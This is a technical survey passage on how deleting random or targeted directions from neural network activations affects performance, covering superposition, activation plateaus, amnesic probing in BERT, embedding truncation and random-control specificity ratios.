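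A network with many more features than dimensions cannot reduce their average overlap much below that of random directions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives a lower bound on the total squared overlap. For n unit vectors in d dimensions, it implies a mean squared overlap of at least (n − d)/(d(n − 1)). With ten times as many features as dimensions, this is about 0.9/d, close to the 1/d expected for random directions. A network can still reduce interference by assigning directions that overlap less to features that often occur together.

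Removing k random directions from a d-dimensional space makes even perpendicular features interfere, because their surviving parts are generally not perpendicular. The mean squared interference between two such features, relative to the squared signal, rises from zero to about k/(d(d − k)). For random features, it rises by the same amount, from 1/d to 1/(d − k), so a deletion curve that follows this formula is not evidence of superposition.

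### From a model's width to deleted directions

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) links interference to loss. Its toy model compresses a list of feature strengths into a narrower layer and then reconstructs the list. Under weak superposition, the model stored only the most common features, and the effect of width on loss depended on how common the rest were. Under strong superposition, it stored all the features in overlapping directions, and the loss fell roughly as 1/width. With 10,240 features and widths from 8 to 1,024, the fitted exponents were 1.01, 1.0 and 0.89 for three different distributions of feature frequency.

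They then examined four families of language models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. In the matrix that turns the final activation into token scores, the mean squared overlap between the tokens' vectors also fell roughly as 1/width. They fitted the loss as a constant that does not depend on model size plus a term that falls as a power of width, and the fitted exponent was 0.91 ± 0.04.

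If the exponent is one, a model trained at width d has a loss of L₀ + C/d, where L₀ does not depend on width. The interference calculation suggests replacing d with d − k after a deletion:

L ≈ L₀ + C/(d − k)

This conjecture predicts that deleting k of d directions multiplies the excess loss, L − L₀, by d/(d − k). Deleting 10% of the directions would multiply the excess by 1.11, deleting half would double it, and deleting 90% would multiply it by ten. The added loss is proportional to k/(d − k). For small deletions this is close to k/d, which agrees with the linear start of the second-order expansion.

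After a random deletion, the squared length of the perpendicular error is about k/(d − k) times that of the shrunken copy of h. If we also assume that the damage is proportional to this ratio, as it might be where normalisation cancels the shrinkage, and that the curvature stays constant, the expansion gives the same curve as before, with added loss proportional to k/(d − k).

The main weakness of the conjecture is that Liu and colleagues compared models trained separately at each width. Training a model at width d − k adapts which features it stores, where it places them and how it reads them to that width. A model cut from d to d − k keeps weights that it learned for the wider layer. In the toy model, the conjecture therefore gives a lower limit on the loss after ablation, because deleting k directions produces another toy model of width d − k, whose loss cannot be lower than the best achievable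 at that width.

After directions are deleted, the toy model can do much worse than this lower limit because nothing corrects the shrinkage of its features. At width 1,000, deleting 100 random directions shrinks each recovered feature by about 10%. The resulting squared error is 0.01 of the squared signal, ten times the average interference from another active feature of equal strength. A transformer's normalisation can remove some of this error. The limit also does not apply to a deletion at one layer of a transformer, because the other layers keep their full width, so such a deletion could do less harm than training a narrower model would.

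Larger language models are usually deeper as well as wider, which complicates the fitted exponent. *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that a transformer's parameter count grows roughly as depth times width squared, so at a fixed size, a wider model must be shallower. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) separates the two effects and finds that losses in the Pythia family fit an inverse-width term and an inverse-depth term. Only the width term is relevant to the conjecture, because deleting directions doesn't change the number of layers.

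Shi and colleagues add that the 1/width law assumes roughly isotropic feature directions and a feature distribution that is not too skewed. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature falls as i^(−α), and the fall is steep enough, the exponent approaches 2(α − 1) instead of 1. They point out that Liu and colleagues measured overlaps only in the output matrix, which does not establish that interference causes the loss throughout the network. They propose testing whether interference predicts how loss changes with width.

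The law also breaks down in narrow layers. *Emergent phases of superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) finds that the toy model's loss falls as 1/width only above a critical width. This width grows as E log(n/E), where n is the number of features and E is the average number active at once. For the paper's example of 10,000 features with 50 active, the expression gives about 265, up to a constant factor. Models trained below the critical width leave some features out, and their loss depends only weakly on width. A model cut below it after training has not learned to leave features out. Its later layers are still set up to read every feature, so its loss could rise well above that of a model trained at the same width.

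### Redundancy and activation plateaus

A network may lose many directions before its output changes. It may store the same information in several directions, as in Jiang's two-copy example, so later layers can use the copies that remain. Later layers may also depend only on whether a feature is present, which they can detect despite moderate interference.

The 50-feature example shows how this can produce a flat start. Suppose a later layer treats a feature as present when its reading exceeds half the surviving signal, and that interference follows a Gaussian distribution. At width 4,096, with 20,000 features in total, the model gives these values:

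| Directions deleted | Interference relative to signal | Chance of detecting an absent feature | Expected false detections |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 0.0003% | 0.06 |
| 50% | 16% | 0.07% | 14 |
| 75% | 22% | 1.2% | 240 |
| 90% | 35% | 7.6% | 1,500 |

Interference roughly triples between the first row and the last, while false detections increase by a factor of about 25,000. The 14 false detections with half the directions removed are still fewer than the 50 real features, but with three-quarters removed, false detections outnumber real features almost five to one. If loss depends on such detections, it should stay nearly flat at first and then climb much faster than d/(d − k).

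Experiments on language models have found flat regions of this kind, called activation plateaus. In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) rotated activations at an early layer of GPT-2 small towards random directions while keeping their length constant. The KL divergence barely changed until the angle reached about 40°. When they started from an artificial random activation instead of a real one, the divergence rose immediately.

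Random deletion turns an activation by 40° when it removes about 41% of the squared length, which takes about 317 random directions on average in GPT-2 small (width 768). If the plateau applied directly to deletion, a researcher could remove that many with little effect. However, Heimersheim and Mendel changed only the last input position, whereas an ablation usually changes every position and also shortens the activations. They also chose random directions to match the mean and covariance of real activations. Uniformly random directions had much less effect, which suggests that the plateau for random deletion could be wider.

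One explanation for plateaus is error correction. Networks that compute with features in superposition need some way to suppress interference, and a random perturbation adds only a little noise to each of thousands of features. Heimersheim and Mendel caution that their result may only show that GPT-2 behaves oddly on unfamiliar activations. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) reports plateaus in six newer models. It also suggests that training may have made the network generally robust, or that later layers may return unusual activations to the region that real activations occupy.

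Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also measured how far an activation could turn towards each of two directions, and towards mixtures of them, before later activations changed by a set amount. They summarised the results with an exponent. A value of 2 means the response depends on a quadratic function of the perturbation, as in the second-order expansion. A value above 2 means mixtures must go further than pure directions to have the same effect. Random directions averaged 2.03, and directions fitted to concepts such as gender or sentiment averaged 2.42. So for random directions, curvature may still describe which perturbations do more harm, even where harm is not proportional to the removed energy. A deletion concentrated on one feature may move the activation off the plateau sooner than one that spreads the same change over many features.

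Plateaus should matter most when many layers follow the deletion, so the loss curve for the same random deletion should start flatter at an early layer than at a late one. Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus: where and how they emerge*, gradually changed one GPT-2 Large activation into another and measured the effect downstream. For some pairs of inputs, the output hardly changed for most of the path and then switched abruptly. Each successive layer made the flat parts flatter and the switch sharper. Holding the outputs of the feed-forward blocks constant removed the plateaus, while doing the same to the attention blocks had little effect.

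*Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) found no stable regions in untrained models, and the boundaries between regions became sharper with training and with model size. The loss on any single input should therefore be flattest at first, and then rise most steeply, in large, well-trained models. The average loss over many inputs could still rise gradually, because different inputs may leave their stable regions at different values of k.

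Measured deletion curves can distinguish the two predictions. Plotting the added loss against k/(d − k) gives a straight line through the origin if the width conjecture holds, and a curve that starts almost flat and then bends upwards if plateaus dominate. Loss is a better measure than accuracy for this comparison, since accuracy can stay flat while the probability of the correct answer is already falling.

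## What random removal costs trained models

In most published experiments, deleting up to a third of an activation's directions at random lowers a trained model's score by about 5% or less, and the score falls steeply only after more are deleted. Few of these experiments were designed to measure random deletion. The most complete curve of score against directions deleted comes from the control condition of amnesic probing, a method Elazar and colleagues built to find out which linguistic properties BERT uses to predict words.

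### Amnesic probing

Elazar and colleagues deleted directions from BERT's 768-dimensional final layer in two settings. In the masked setting, which matches most of BERT's training, a placeholder replaces the word to be predicted, and BERT predicts about 57% of words correctly. In the unmasked setting, the word stays in the input, and accuracy is about 94%.

They tested six properties: phrase starts, phrase ends, named entities, coarse part-of-speech tags, fine part-of-speech tags, and syntactic dependency labels such as subject and object. For each property, they ran INLP on labelled words until a new linear classifier scored within one point of always guessing the most common label. They then passed the ablated activations to BERT's word-prediction layer, without retraining it, and measured word accuracy and the KL divergence between the original and new predictions.

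As a control, Elazar and colleagues deleted the same number of random directions as in the targeted deletion. They filled vectors with uniformly distributed random numbers and built a projection from them the way INLP does. They count a property as used only if the targeted deletion does more damage than the random one.

The table gives word accuracy in percent after each deletion. The intact model scored 94.12% (unmasked) and 56.98% (masked) on the data for part-of-speech tags and dependency labels, and 94.00% and 57.71% on the data for the other three properties.

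| Property | Directions (unmasked) | Random | Targeted | Directions (masked) | Random | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase end | 22 | 93.86 | 94.32 | 52 | 57.27 | 56.19 |
| Phrase start | 36 | 93.75 | 94.21 | 35 | 57.46 | 56.89 |
| Named entities | 133 | 92.56 | 83.14 | 95 | 56.88 | 48.39 |
| Coarse part of speech | 264 | 89.65 | 61.92 | 240 | 54.55 | 33.28 |
| Fine part of speech | 585 | 56.47 | 12.31 | 675 | 24.69 | 6.01 |
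| Dependency labels | 738 | 12.31 | 7.05 | 820 | 4.67 | 4.67 |

By this rule, BERT uses named entities and both kinds of part-of-speech tag. The result is clearest for the coarse tags, where the unmasked control lost only 4.5 points and the targeted deletion lost 32.2. The errors are also consistent with a loss of grammatical information. For 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, BERT predicted a noun or verb 200 times before the targeted deletion and 3,982 times after it.

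For phrase boundaries, the targeted deletion slightly improved accuracy in the unmasked setting, so there is no evidence there that the model uses them. In the masked setting, it did 0.6 and 1.1 points more damage than the control. Dependency labels are harder to judge because the unmasked deletions covered 738 of 768 directions and left both versions of the model nearly useless, and the masked results are identical. Elazar and colleagues count dependency labels as important based on the unmasked result.

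A second control tests whether the targeted deletion removed only the intended property. Elazar and colleagues appended a learned vector of 32 numbers that identified each word's true label, then fine-tuned the word-prediction layer. In the unmasked setting, word-prediction accuracy rose to between 92.7% and 97.3% for five properties but only to 73.8% for dependency labels. The deletion for dependency labels was evidently large enough to destroy other information too.

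### The random control as a deletion curve

In the unmasked control, deleting up to 36 random directions barely changes BERT's accuracy. Accuracy is 1.4 points down at 133 directions (17% of the width) and 4.5 points down at 264 (34%). It then drops to 56.5% at 585 (76%) and to 12.3% at 738 (96%). Accuracy follows a similar pattern in the masked condition, with 96% of the intact model's accuracy left after 240 deletions and 43% after 675.

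One of the masked counts, 820, is larger than the layer's width of 768. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) explains that INLP counts one direction per label in each round, so 20 rounds with 41 dependency labels make 820. The layer has only 768 perpendicular directions, so 820 random vectors span all of it, and deleting them leaves a vector of zeros for every word. The word-prediction layer then makes the same guess everywhere, which is right 4.67% of the time. The targeted deletion gave the same accuracy and the same KL divergence, 7.77, so it had probably removed everything as well.

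Dobrzeniecka and colleagues repeated the experiment for part-of-speech tags and dependency labels, which adds data points to the unmasked curve. Accuracy was 94.05% after deleting 12 random directions, 93.98% after 41, 93.85% after 45, 90.21% after 240 and 4.86% after 765. A second set of controls with 12, 41 and 45 directions differed from the first by 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points. Setting random coordinates to zero gave the same results as deleting random directions.

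Elazar and colleagues do not say whether their uniform random numbers were centred on zero, which matters for very small controls. If the numbers lay between 0 and 1, about three-quarters of each vector's squared length would lie along the direction with equal entries in every coordinate. A control built from one such vector would therefore delete nearly the same direction every time. A control built from k vectors would delete a share of about 3k/(3k + 1) of that direction. For 22 vectors the share is 98.5%, and the control's other 21 dimensions would be close to random. At the ranks in the table, centred and uncentred controls would therefore differ by one direction, which would matter only if BERT's activations were unusually large along it.

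After a random deletion of rank k, the cosine between the original and ablated activations should be about √(1 − k/768). That is 0.99 for 12 directions, 0.97 for 41 and 0.83 for 240, and Dobrzeniecka and colleagues measured the same values in their reproduction.

### When the control deletes more than the target

The reproduction reversed one of the original conclusions. For fine part-of-speech tags, the original INLP run took 13 rounds, for a count of 585 directions, while the new one took 17 rounds, for a count of 765. Accuracy after the targeted deletion hardly changed, from 12.3% to 14.6%. Accuracy after the random deletion fell from 56.5% to 4.9%, because the four extra rounds increased the number of random directions deleted over the range where accuracy drops fastest. The random deletion now did more damage than the targeted one, so Dobrzeniecka and colleagues report that they could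 not reproduce the effect of fine tags.

But the two deletions in the reproduction did not have the same rank. INLP's directions can overlap, and removing 765 of them lowered the rank of the test activations by only 617, from 739 to 122. Random vectors are almost never linearly dependent, so the control left three dimensions. Linear interpolation between the original results at 585 and 738 directions suggests that a random deletion of rank 617 would leave accuracy near 47%, far above the 14.6% of the targeted deletion. If the ranks had matched, the original conclusion would probably have held. The rank figures are numerical estimates and contain some error. In one case, the estimated rank rises by 17 after a projection, which is impossible in exact arithmetic.

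The same problem affects dependency labels. INLP's 779 directions reduced the rank by 629, while the control removed every dimension of the layer's representation. Counting a probe's weight vectors is therefore a poor way to choose k for a large ablation, and measuring the rank of the targeted projection would be better.

Smaller deletions largely avoid the difficulty. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues also tried mean projection, which deletes, for each label, the direction from the average activation of all other words to the average activation of words with that label. For fine tags, it deleted 45 directions and lowered accuracy from 94.1% to 65.4%, whereas deleting 45 random directions lowered it by 0.3 points. At that rank, accuracy under random deletion barely changes with the number of directions, so a miscount of ten or twenty would not affect the comparison.

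### BERT's curve and the width conjecture

These results can illustrate the conjecture that deleting k of d directions multiplies the excess loss by d/(d − k), but they can't test it, because the conjecture concerns loss and the experiments report accuracy. The table uses the unmasked error rate, relative to the intact model's, as a rough substitute for excess loss.

| Directions deleted | d/(d − k) | Error rate relative to intact model | KL divergence |
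|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 1.03 | 1.02 | 0.01 |
| 133 | 1.21 | 1.24 | 0.08 |
| 264 | 1.52 | 1.76 | 0.36 |
| 585 | 4.20 | 7.40 | 4.61 |
| 738 | 25.6 | 14.9 | 8.11 |

The error rate follows the formula closely up to 133 directions and then rises faster than the formula predicts. In the last row, it is lower than predicted because the error rate has a ceiling. Even with the layer emptied, the model makes only 16 times as many errors as the intact model.

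KL divergence is closer to a loss. If the conjecture held and BERT's probabilities were accurate, KL divergence would be proportional to k/(d − k). Between 133 and 585 deletions, k/(d − k) grows 15-fold and the unmasked KL divergence 58-fold. The growth is much more similar in the masked setting, where k/(d − k) grows 51-fold and KL divergence 61-fold between 95 and 675 deletions.

The unmasked curve probably bends upward because BERT is more confident when it can see the word. The correct answer then usually scores much higher than any other, and interference from the deletion has to overcome that gap before the prediction changes. For many predictions, the top scores are closer together when the word is hidden, so even small deletions have an effect. Activation plateaus that come from later layers cannot explain the bend, because only the word-prediction layer follows the deletion.

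### Deletions that do less harm than random ones

Some deletions harm a model less than a random deletion of the same size. *Your CLIP has 164 dimensions of noise* (Grzywaczewski, Płudowski and Biecek, 2026) shows this for CLIP and SigLIP, two families of models that represent images and captions as vectors in a shared space. These models can classify an image without further training by comparing the image's vector with the vectors of the class names. The study counts an answer as correct if the right class is among the five closest.

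They computed the covariance of the vectors for about 1.45 million images and a million captions, and found the directions with the least variance. In the largest model, SigLIP2 ViT-L/16, 405 of 1,024 directions fell below their cut-off. Deleting all 405 lowered accuracy from 89.0% to 88.4%, while deleting 405 random coordinates lowered it to an average of 83.9% over 500 draws. This average contradicts a remark in an appendix that the model can benefit slightly from random deletion.

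The other five models show the same pattern. In CLIP ViT-L/14, deleting the 164 lowest-variance directions out of 768 lowered performance by 0.1 points, compared with 1.9 points for deleting 164 random coordinates. In the smaller CLIP models, which had only 14 and 21 low-variance directions, deleting those directions caused no measurable drop.

Differences in variance are a plausible cause. The cut-off was about 0.025% of the total variance per direction, so the 405 directions in the largest model together held at most about 10% of the variance, whereas 405 randomly chosen coordinates hold 40% on average.

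A targeted deletion can therefore do less damage than its random control because it removes less of the activation. This may be true of the phrase-boundary directions in unmasked BERT. Elazar and colleagues suggest that phrase information slightly harms BERT's predictions at that layer, but their results do not rule out the simpler possibility that the deleted directions had little variance. Experiments on text embeddings show, however, that low-variance directions can still be important.

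### Half of a text embedding

A text embedding is a single vector that represents a whole passage. Search engines use embeddings to match queries with documents. In *Randomly Removing 50% of Dimensions in Text Embeddings has Minimal Impact*, Takeshita, Takeshita and colleagues (2025) deleted random coordinates from the embeddings of six models and tested them on 14 retrieval and 12 classification datasets, repeating each deletion ten times.

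With half the coordinates removed at random, the six models kept 95.4% to 98.2% of their classification scores. Five of the six kept at least 94.6% of their retrieval scores. Contriever kept only 87.3%, so the paper's summary figure of less than 10% loss does not hold for every model. The ten random draws gave similar results.

Takeshita and colleagues also halved the embeddings with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of highest variance. In most cases this did less damage than random deletion, in line with the CLIP results. But on retrieval, Contriever kept only 77.3% of its score, and E5-large kept 90.6%, compared with 95.9% after random deletion. The low-variance half of those embeddings therefore seems to contain information that matters for retrieval. The comparison is imperfect because they computed the principal components from 20,000 sentences in a different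 dataset.

They then looked at why embeddings tolerate so much deletion. Deleting one coordinate at a time, they found many whose removal raised the average score, including 430 of 1,024 in E5-large on classification. They propose that random deletion does little net harm because it removes harmful coordinates along with useful ones.

That explanation may be too strong. Deleting a single coordinate changed E5-large's classification score by less than 0.001. For changes this small, the gradient term in the expansion of the loss can have either sign, so some coordinates would appear harmful even in a model with no special set of harmful ones. Deleting all the apparently harmful coordinates did raise Sentence-T5's retrieval score above the original. But Takeshita and colleagues don't describe using separate data to choose the coordinates and test the result, so selection may account for part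 of the gain.

A simpler reason is that neither benchmark relies on fixed weights fitted to the complete embedding. Retrieval compares a shortened query with shortened documents, so it depends only on the geometry of the shortened vectors, which is the case the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma covers. The classification benchmark trains a new classifier on the shortened embeddings.

### Half of a language model's last activation

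Takeshita and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with fixed weights. They removed either the first or the last half of the final activation's coordinates, along with the matching half of the matrix that turns the activation into token scores. These halves were not random, but the two choices gave similar results on most tasks.

On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, Llama's accuracy fell from 68.1% to about 58%, and Qwen's fell from 71.8% to 70.9%. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama's accuracy fell from 76.4% to about 1%, and Qwen's fell from 76.6% to 4.5% or 1.1%, depending on the half. The MMLU figures may be unreliable, because the paper's appendix lists exactly the same numbers for another benchmark, HellaSwag.

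On SQuAD v2, a reading test in which some questions have no answer, Llama's score fell from 51.87 to 50.07 and Qwen's from 50.12 to 50.07. These small drops do not show that the shortened models could still read the passages, because a model that declined every question would also score 50.07. Of the 11,873 questions in the benchmark's development set, 5,945 (50.07%) are unanswerable, and the scoring method uses the most favourable threshold for declining to answer.

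The contrast between MMLU and GSM8K probably comes from how many times the model has to be right per question. An MMLU answer takes one comparison between four options, while a GSM8K answer takes a long chain of tokens, each picked from the entire vocabulary. If a deletion left each token with a 97% chance of being acceptable, a 100-token solution would succeed only about 5% of the time.

In the forum post *Each Llama3-8b text uses a different "random" subspace of the activation space*, tailcalled (2024) collected Llama-3-8B's vectors for a short text at every layer and token, ranked their directions by size, and restricted the output of every block to the top n directions. With 1,886 of the 4,096 directions kept, the model gave the text the same probability as the intact model did.

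This deletion removes the directions that the text uses least, so it is not random. The figure of 1,886 also depends on the length of the text. About 70 tokens at 32 layers give some 2,300 vectors, which can span at most that many directions, so 1,886 is most of the directions the text could have used. When tailcalled let the restricted model write freely, it stayed on topic but its grammar broke down. As with GSM8K, one favourable score did not mean that the model could still generate text.

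The overlap between subspaces for different texts was within about 1% of what random subspaces of the same rank would show. In a larger run with 1,291 generated texts, even the least-used direction belonged to the subspaces of about half of them. tailcalled presents the work as a null result from a few days of exploration.

### What moves the curves

The table compares the results for random deletion by the share of the width removed. The last column gives the score after deletion as a percentage of the intact model's score.

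| Share removed | Model and task | Score kept |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | BERT, unmasked words | 99.9% |
| 4% | CLIP ViT-B/16, image classification | 99.3% |
| 17% | BERT, unmasked words | 98.5% |
| 21% | CLIP ViT-L/14, image classification | 97.9% |
| 34% | BERT, unmasked words | 95.3% |
| 40% | SigLIP2 ViT-L/16, image classification | 94.3% |
| 50% | Six text embedding models, classification | 95.4–98.2% |
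| 50% | Six text embedding models, retrieval | 87.3–99.6% |
| 76% | BERT, unmasked words | 60.0% |
| 96% | BERT, unmasked words | 13.1% |

The agreement below 40% is striking for such different models, but all of these deletions come at or after the last layer, and most of the tasks have a wide margin between right and wrong answers. The pattern does not always hold on harder tasks. Jiang deleted 256 random directions, a third of the width, from Pythia-160M. The relative drop in performance was 0.024 on a task that asks whether a count is odd or even, and 0.418 on a task about matching brackets. Jiang chose the layer separately for each task, so the choice of layer may explain part of this gap.

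Even within one task, the effect of random removal on accuracy varies between kinds of input. When Elazar and colleagues deleted 240 random directions in masked BERT, average accuracy fell by 2.4 points. Accuracy on pronouns fell by 8.4 points and on adverbs by 5.7, while accuracy on determiners rose by 1.2. A small average drop can therefore include a much larger drop on some kinds of input.

The measured effect of random removal can depend as much on the readout as on the task. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of how language models represent the language of a text, a probe that identifies the language kept an accuracy of 1.000 after random deletion at every rank tested. Such a probe has too much margin to reveal any damage from the control. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) measures how well added vectors can steer a model's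 answers to a personality questionnaire. After rank-matched random deletions, between 94% and 117% of the steering effect remained. Yet in 6 of 42 comparisons, deleting the random subspace did as much damage as deleting the targeted one, so the damage in those cases was not specific to the targeted subspace, even though random deletion did little damage on average.

Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025), in *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, found that how far an embedding can be shortened depends heavily on its use. They kept only the first coordinates and checked that keeping random ones gave similar results. Cutting gte-Qwen2's embeddings from 3,584 coordinates to 8 reduced classification performance only a little, but cutting them to 512 already lowered retrieval performance by about 1.5 points. Retrieval needs more coordinates because ranking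 similar documents depends on many small differences, whereas a few directions are enough to tell two classes apart.

Tsukagoshi and Sasano link this robustness to anisotropy, because the prompts for classification and clustering produced embeddings that were less isotropic and had fewer effective dimensions. Takeshita and colleagues found no strong link when they followed two models through training, but they could easily have missed an effect. A standard isotropy score moved only from about 0.07 to 0.08 during the training of one of their models, whereas it differed about tenfold between Tsukagoshi and Sasano's prompts. The comparison between prompts does not establish a cause, however, because the task changed along with the isotropy.

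Training can also change which coordinates are safe to delete. Matryoshka training adds terms to the loss so that the first 64, 128 or 256 coordinates of an embedding work on their own. *To MRL or not to MRL* (Takeshita, Takeshita and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of models that differed only in whether they had this training. The ordinary models did as well or better until about 80% of the coordinates were removed, and Matryoshka training helped only beyond that point. The paper calls its method random truncation, but it always removes the last coordinates. The first coordinates of the Matryoshka models had much more variance than the later ones, so deleting coordinates at random would test those models differently.

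Layers after the deletion can repair some of the damage. Elazar and colleagues deleted coarse part-of-speech information at one layer of unmasked BERT and trained new probes on the layers above. These probes lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy after deletions in the first seven layers, but 17 to 46 points after deletions higher up. Masked BERT showed the opposite trend, and after a deletion at the second layer, the later probes never exceeded 42% accuracy.

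Those figures describe targeted deletions. For the effect on word prediction, Elazar and colleagues plot only the difference between targeted and random damage at each layer. The largest difference was 41 points, for coarse tags at layer 11 in unmasked BERT. The difference does not show how much damage random deletion did by itself, so these results cannot establish whether random deletion does less damage at early layers, as the work on activation plateaus would predict.

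## Removing one or a few directions

Many recent ablation experiments delete one or a few directions from layers with thousands of coordinates. Deleting that many random directions has almost no effect on most measures of performance, so a targeted deletion can do more damage than its random control even if it does only slight damage. If the targeted deletion does no damage either, the result is hard to interpret.

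### How little a random direction removes

The k/d law implies that deleting one random direction from a layer of width 8,192 removes 0.012% of an activation's squared length on average, which turns the activation by about 0.6°. Heimersheim and Mendel had to turn GPT-2 small's activations by about 40° before its predictions changed much.

A random direction is also nearly perpendicular to the target. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives this as a reason why random directions are a suitable control, and reports cosines of 0 ± 0.02 with its target direction in Qwen3-4B. But 0.02 is 1/√d for that model's width of d = 2,560, so almost any random vector would meet this standard.

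Fitted directions start with an advantage over random ones because they usually lie where activations vary more. In all five sets of activations in *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces*, the fitted direction held more variance than all 500 random directions. The random directions' average share of the variance matches 1/d, where d is the width of the activations, for the widest set (2,048) and the narrowest (384).

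In the widest set, from Qwen2.5-3B, deleting the fitted direction lowered a new probe's R² from 0.781 to 0.273. That drop is large, but the probe predicts the same scores that the experimenter used to fit the direction. It shows that much of the readable information about those scores lay along one direction, which is a weaker finding than a change in the model's behaviour would be.

### Deleting the answer itself

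If neither a small targeted deletion nor its random control has any effect, the rule from amnesic probing gives no evidence that the network uses the property. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (Rozanova et al., 2023) tested this rule on a task where the features that determine the answer were known.

The task is natural language inference, in which a classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another. In the dataset, the second sentence repeats the first with one noun phrase replaced by a more general, more specific or unrelated one. "Somebody ate apples" implies "somebody ate fruit", but "nobody ate apples" does not imply "nobody ate fruit". The correct answer therefore depends on both the relation between the two phrases and whether the context preserves or reverses the direction of the inference.

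Rozanova and colleagues ran INLP on each feature, on the two combined, and on the correct answer. They deleted the directions it found from the activation that feeds the final classifier, so no later transformer layer could compensate for the deletion. The features have only two or three values each, so INLP finds few directions per round. Deleting small numbers of random directions consistently left accuracy unchanged.

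In the two most accurate models, deleting either feature alone changed accuracy by at most 0.11 points. The table gives the results for the combined features and the answer label. The names in brackets are the datasets used to train each model.

| Model | Accuracy before | Change, both features deleted | Change, answer label deleted | Label probe, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (MNLI, HELP) | 79.8% | +0.3 | −1.6 | 78.1%, 40.6% |
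| RoBERTa (double fine-tuning) | 80.2% | −1.7 | −16.5 | 82.8%, 57.9% |
| RoBERTa (MNLI) | 57.4% | −2.3 | +0.1 | 73.6%, 58.3% |
| BERT (SNLI, HELP) | 45.9% | +13.7 | 0.0 | 47.1%, 47.4% |
| BERT (SNLI) | 49.4% | +7.5 | 0.0 | 42.4%, 42.2% |

The first row is the clearest case. INLP reduced the label probe to 41%, but the classifier still answered 78% of questions correctly. By the amnesic rule, there would be no evidence that this classifier uses information about its own answer. The other rows are weaker evidence. In both BERT models, the label probe's accuracy barely moved, so the deletion had removed little or no information that the classifier could have used. In the other two RoBERTa models, the probe still scored 58% afterwards, so the deletion was probably incomplete, although one of these models still lost 16.5 points.

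Rozanova and colleagues suggest that the activations store the information redundantly and that INLP removed too few dimensions to matter. This does not fully explain the first row, where the classifier had 78% accuracy on the ablated activations but INLP's probes reached only 41%. A linear classifier with 78% accuracy would itself be a better linear probe than INLP's, so either INLP's probes missed directions that a linear classifier could use, or the classifier is not linear. The standard RoBERTa classifier has a nonlinear hidden layer, so it may have used information that linear probes cannot detect.

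### Keeping only the probe's directions

As an alternative, Rozanova and colleagues used "mnestic" probing, which keeps the subspace that INLP finds and deletes everything else, replacing h with QQᵀh instead of h − QQᵀh. Keeping 10 directions in a layer of width 1,024 means deleting the other 1,014. Random deletion on this scale does severe damage, as it did to BERT's word predictions, so a targeted subspace has room to do better than its control.

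Keeping the directions for the answer label, or for the two features combined, raised accuracy sharply within the first few directions, much faster than keeping random ones. Keeping the directions for the relation between the phrases worked almost as well. Keeping the directions for context raised accuracy only slightly faster than keeping random ones, so Rozanova and colleagues do not conclude that the classifier depends on the context directions.

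Keeping enough directions restores accuracy to its original level, whichever directions they are, so a keep-only result should be compared with results from several random subspaces of the same rank. With as few as three random dimensions, accuracy sometimes matched the intact model's and sometimes fell far below it. Rozanova and colleagues warn that a single lucky draw could lead a researcher to dismiss a relevant feature. Some variation is expected at such low ranks, because the share of a vector's squared length that three random directions keep has a standard deviation of about 82% of its mean.

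Keep-only probing tests whether a subspace contains enough information for the classifier to work, while deletion tests whether the classifier can work without that subspace. In Jiang's two-copy example, either copy is enough, so deleting one may do no harm.

### Harmless deletions of information that models use

A random control of low rank is harmless only if k is also small compared with d. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer models with widths of 16, 32 and 64 to match nested brackets. At these widths, deleting two random directions removes between 3% and 12.5% of the squared length on average. Deleting random subspaces of low rank substantially reduced accuracy, whereas deleting probe-aligned subspaces of the same rank, which encoded the distance between brackets, had almost no effect on it.

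Removing the distance subspace from the residual stream did little harm, but this does not show that the models ignore distance. Sharma and colleagues also edited the queries and keys, the vectors that determine which positions an attention block attends to, and found that the decoded directions help to compute attention, including the link from a closing bracket to its matching opener. When they blocked that link, accuracy on long-distance pairs fell by 0.967, compared with 0.014 when they blocked a random connection.

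The choice of layer can also hide an effect. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) deleted one direction associated with language from Qwen 3.5-2B as it wrote Chinese. Deletions at early and middle layers left the share of Chinese characters near its usual 0.890, while a deletion at the final layer reduced it to 0.176. Later layers may restore a component deleted at an early layer, so some experimenters delete the same direction at every layer.

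### A specificity ratio that grows with width

When removing a targeted direction has an effect, dividing that effect by the random control's effect can produce a very large number. In *Geometric Evolution Maps*, Henry (2026) studied 29 language models and 17 concepts, such as negation, urgency and deception. For each concept, Henry collected about 250 pairs of sentences, one expressing the concept and one not, and used the difference between the two groups' mean activations as the concept's direction. Henry then measured the separation between the groups at the model's final layer, defined as the distance between their means divided by the spread within them.

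Henry deleted each concept's direction and, separately, ten random directions. Across 472 concept-model pairs, deleting the concept direction removed 66.3% of the separation on average, while deleting a random direction removed 0.07%. The median ratio of the two effects was 2,552.

Henry warns against reading this ratio as an effect size. A random unit vector has an expected squared overlap of 1/d with any fixed direction, and in every model the average random reduction was within a factor of four of 1/d. Dividing by a number near 1/d is almost the same as multiplying by d:

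specificity ratio ≈ share of separation removed × d

If the concept direction always removed 66.3% and random directions removed exactly 1/d, the ratio would depend only on the width:

| Width | Random reduction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.195% | 339 |
| 2,048 | 0.049% | 1,358 |
| 5,120 | 0.020% | 3,395 |

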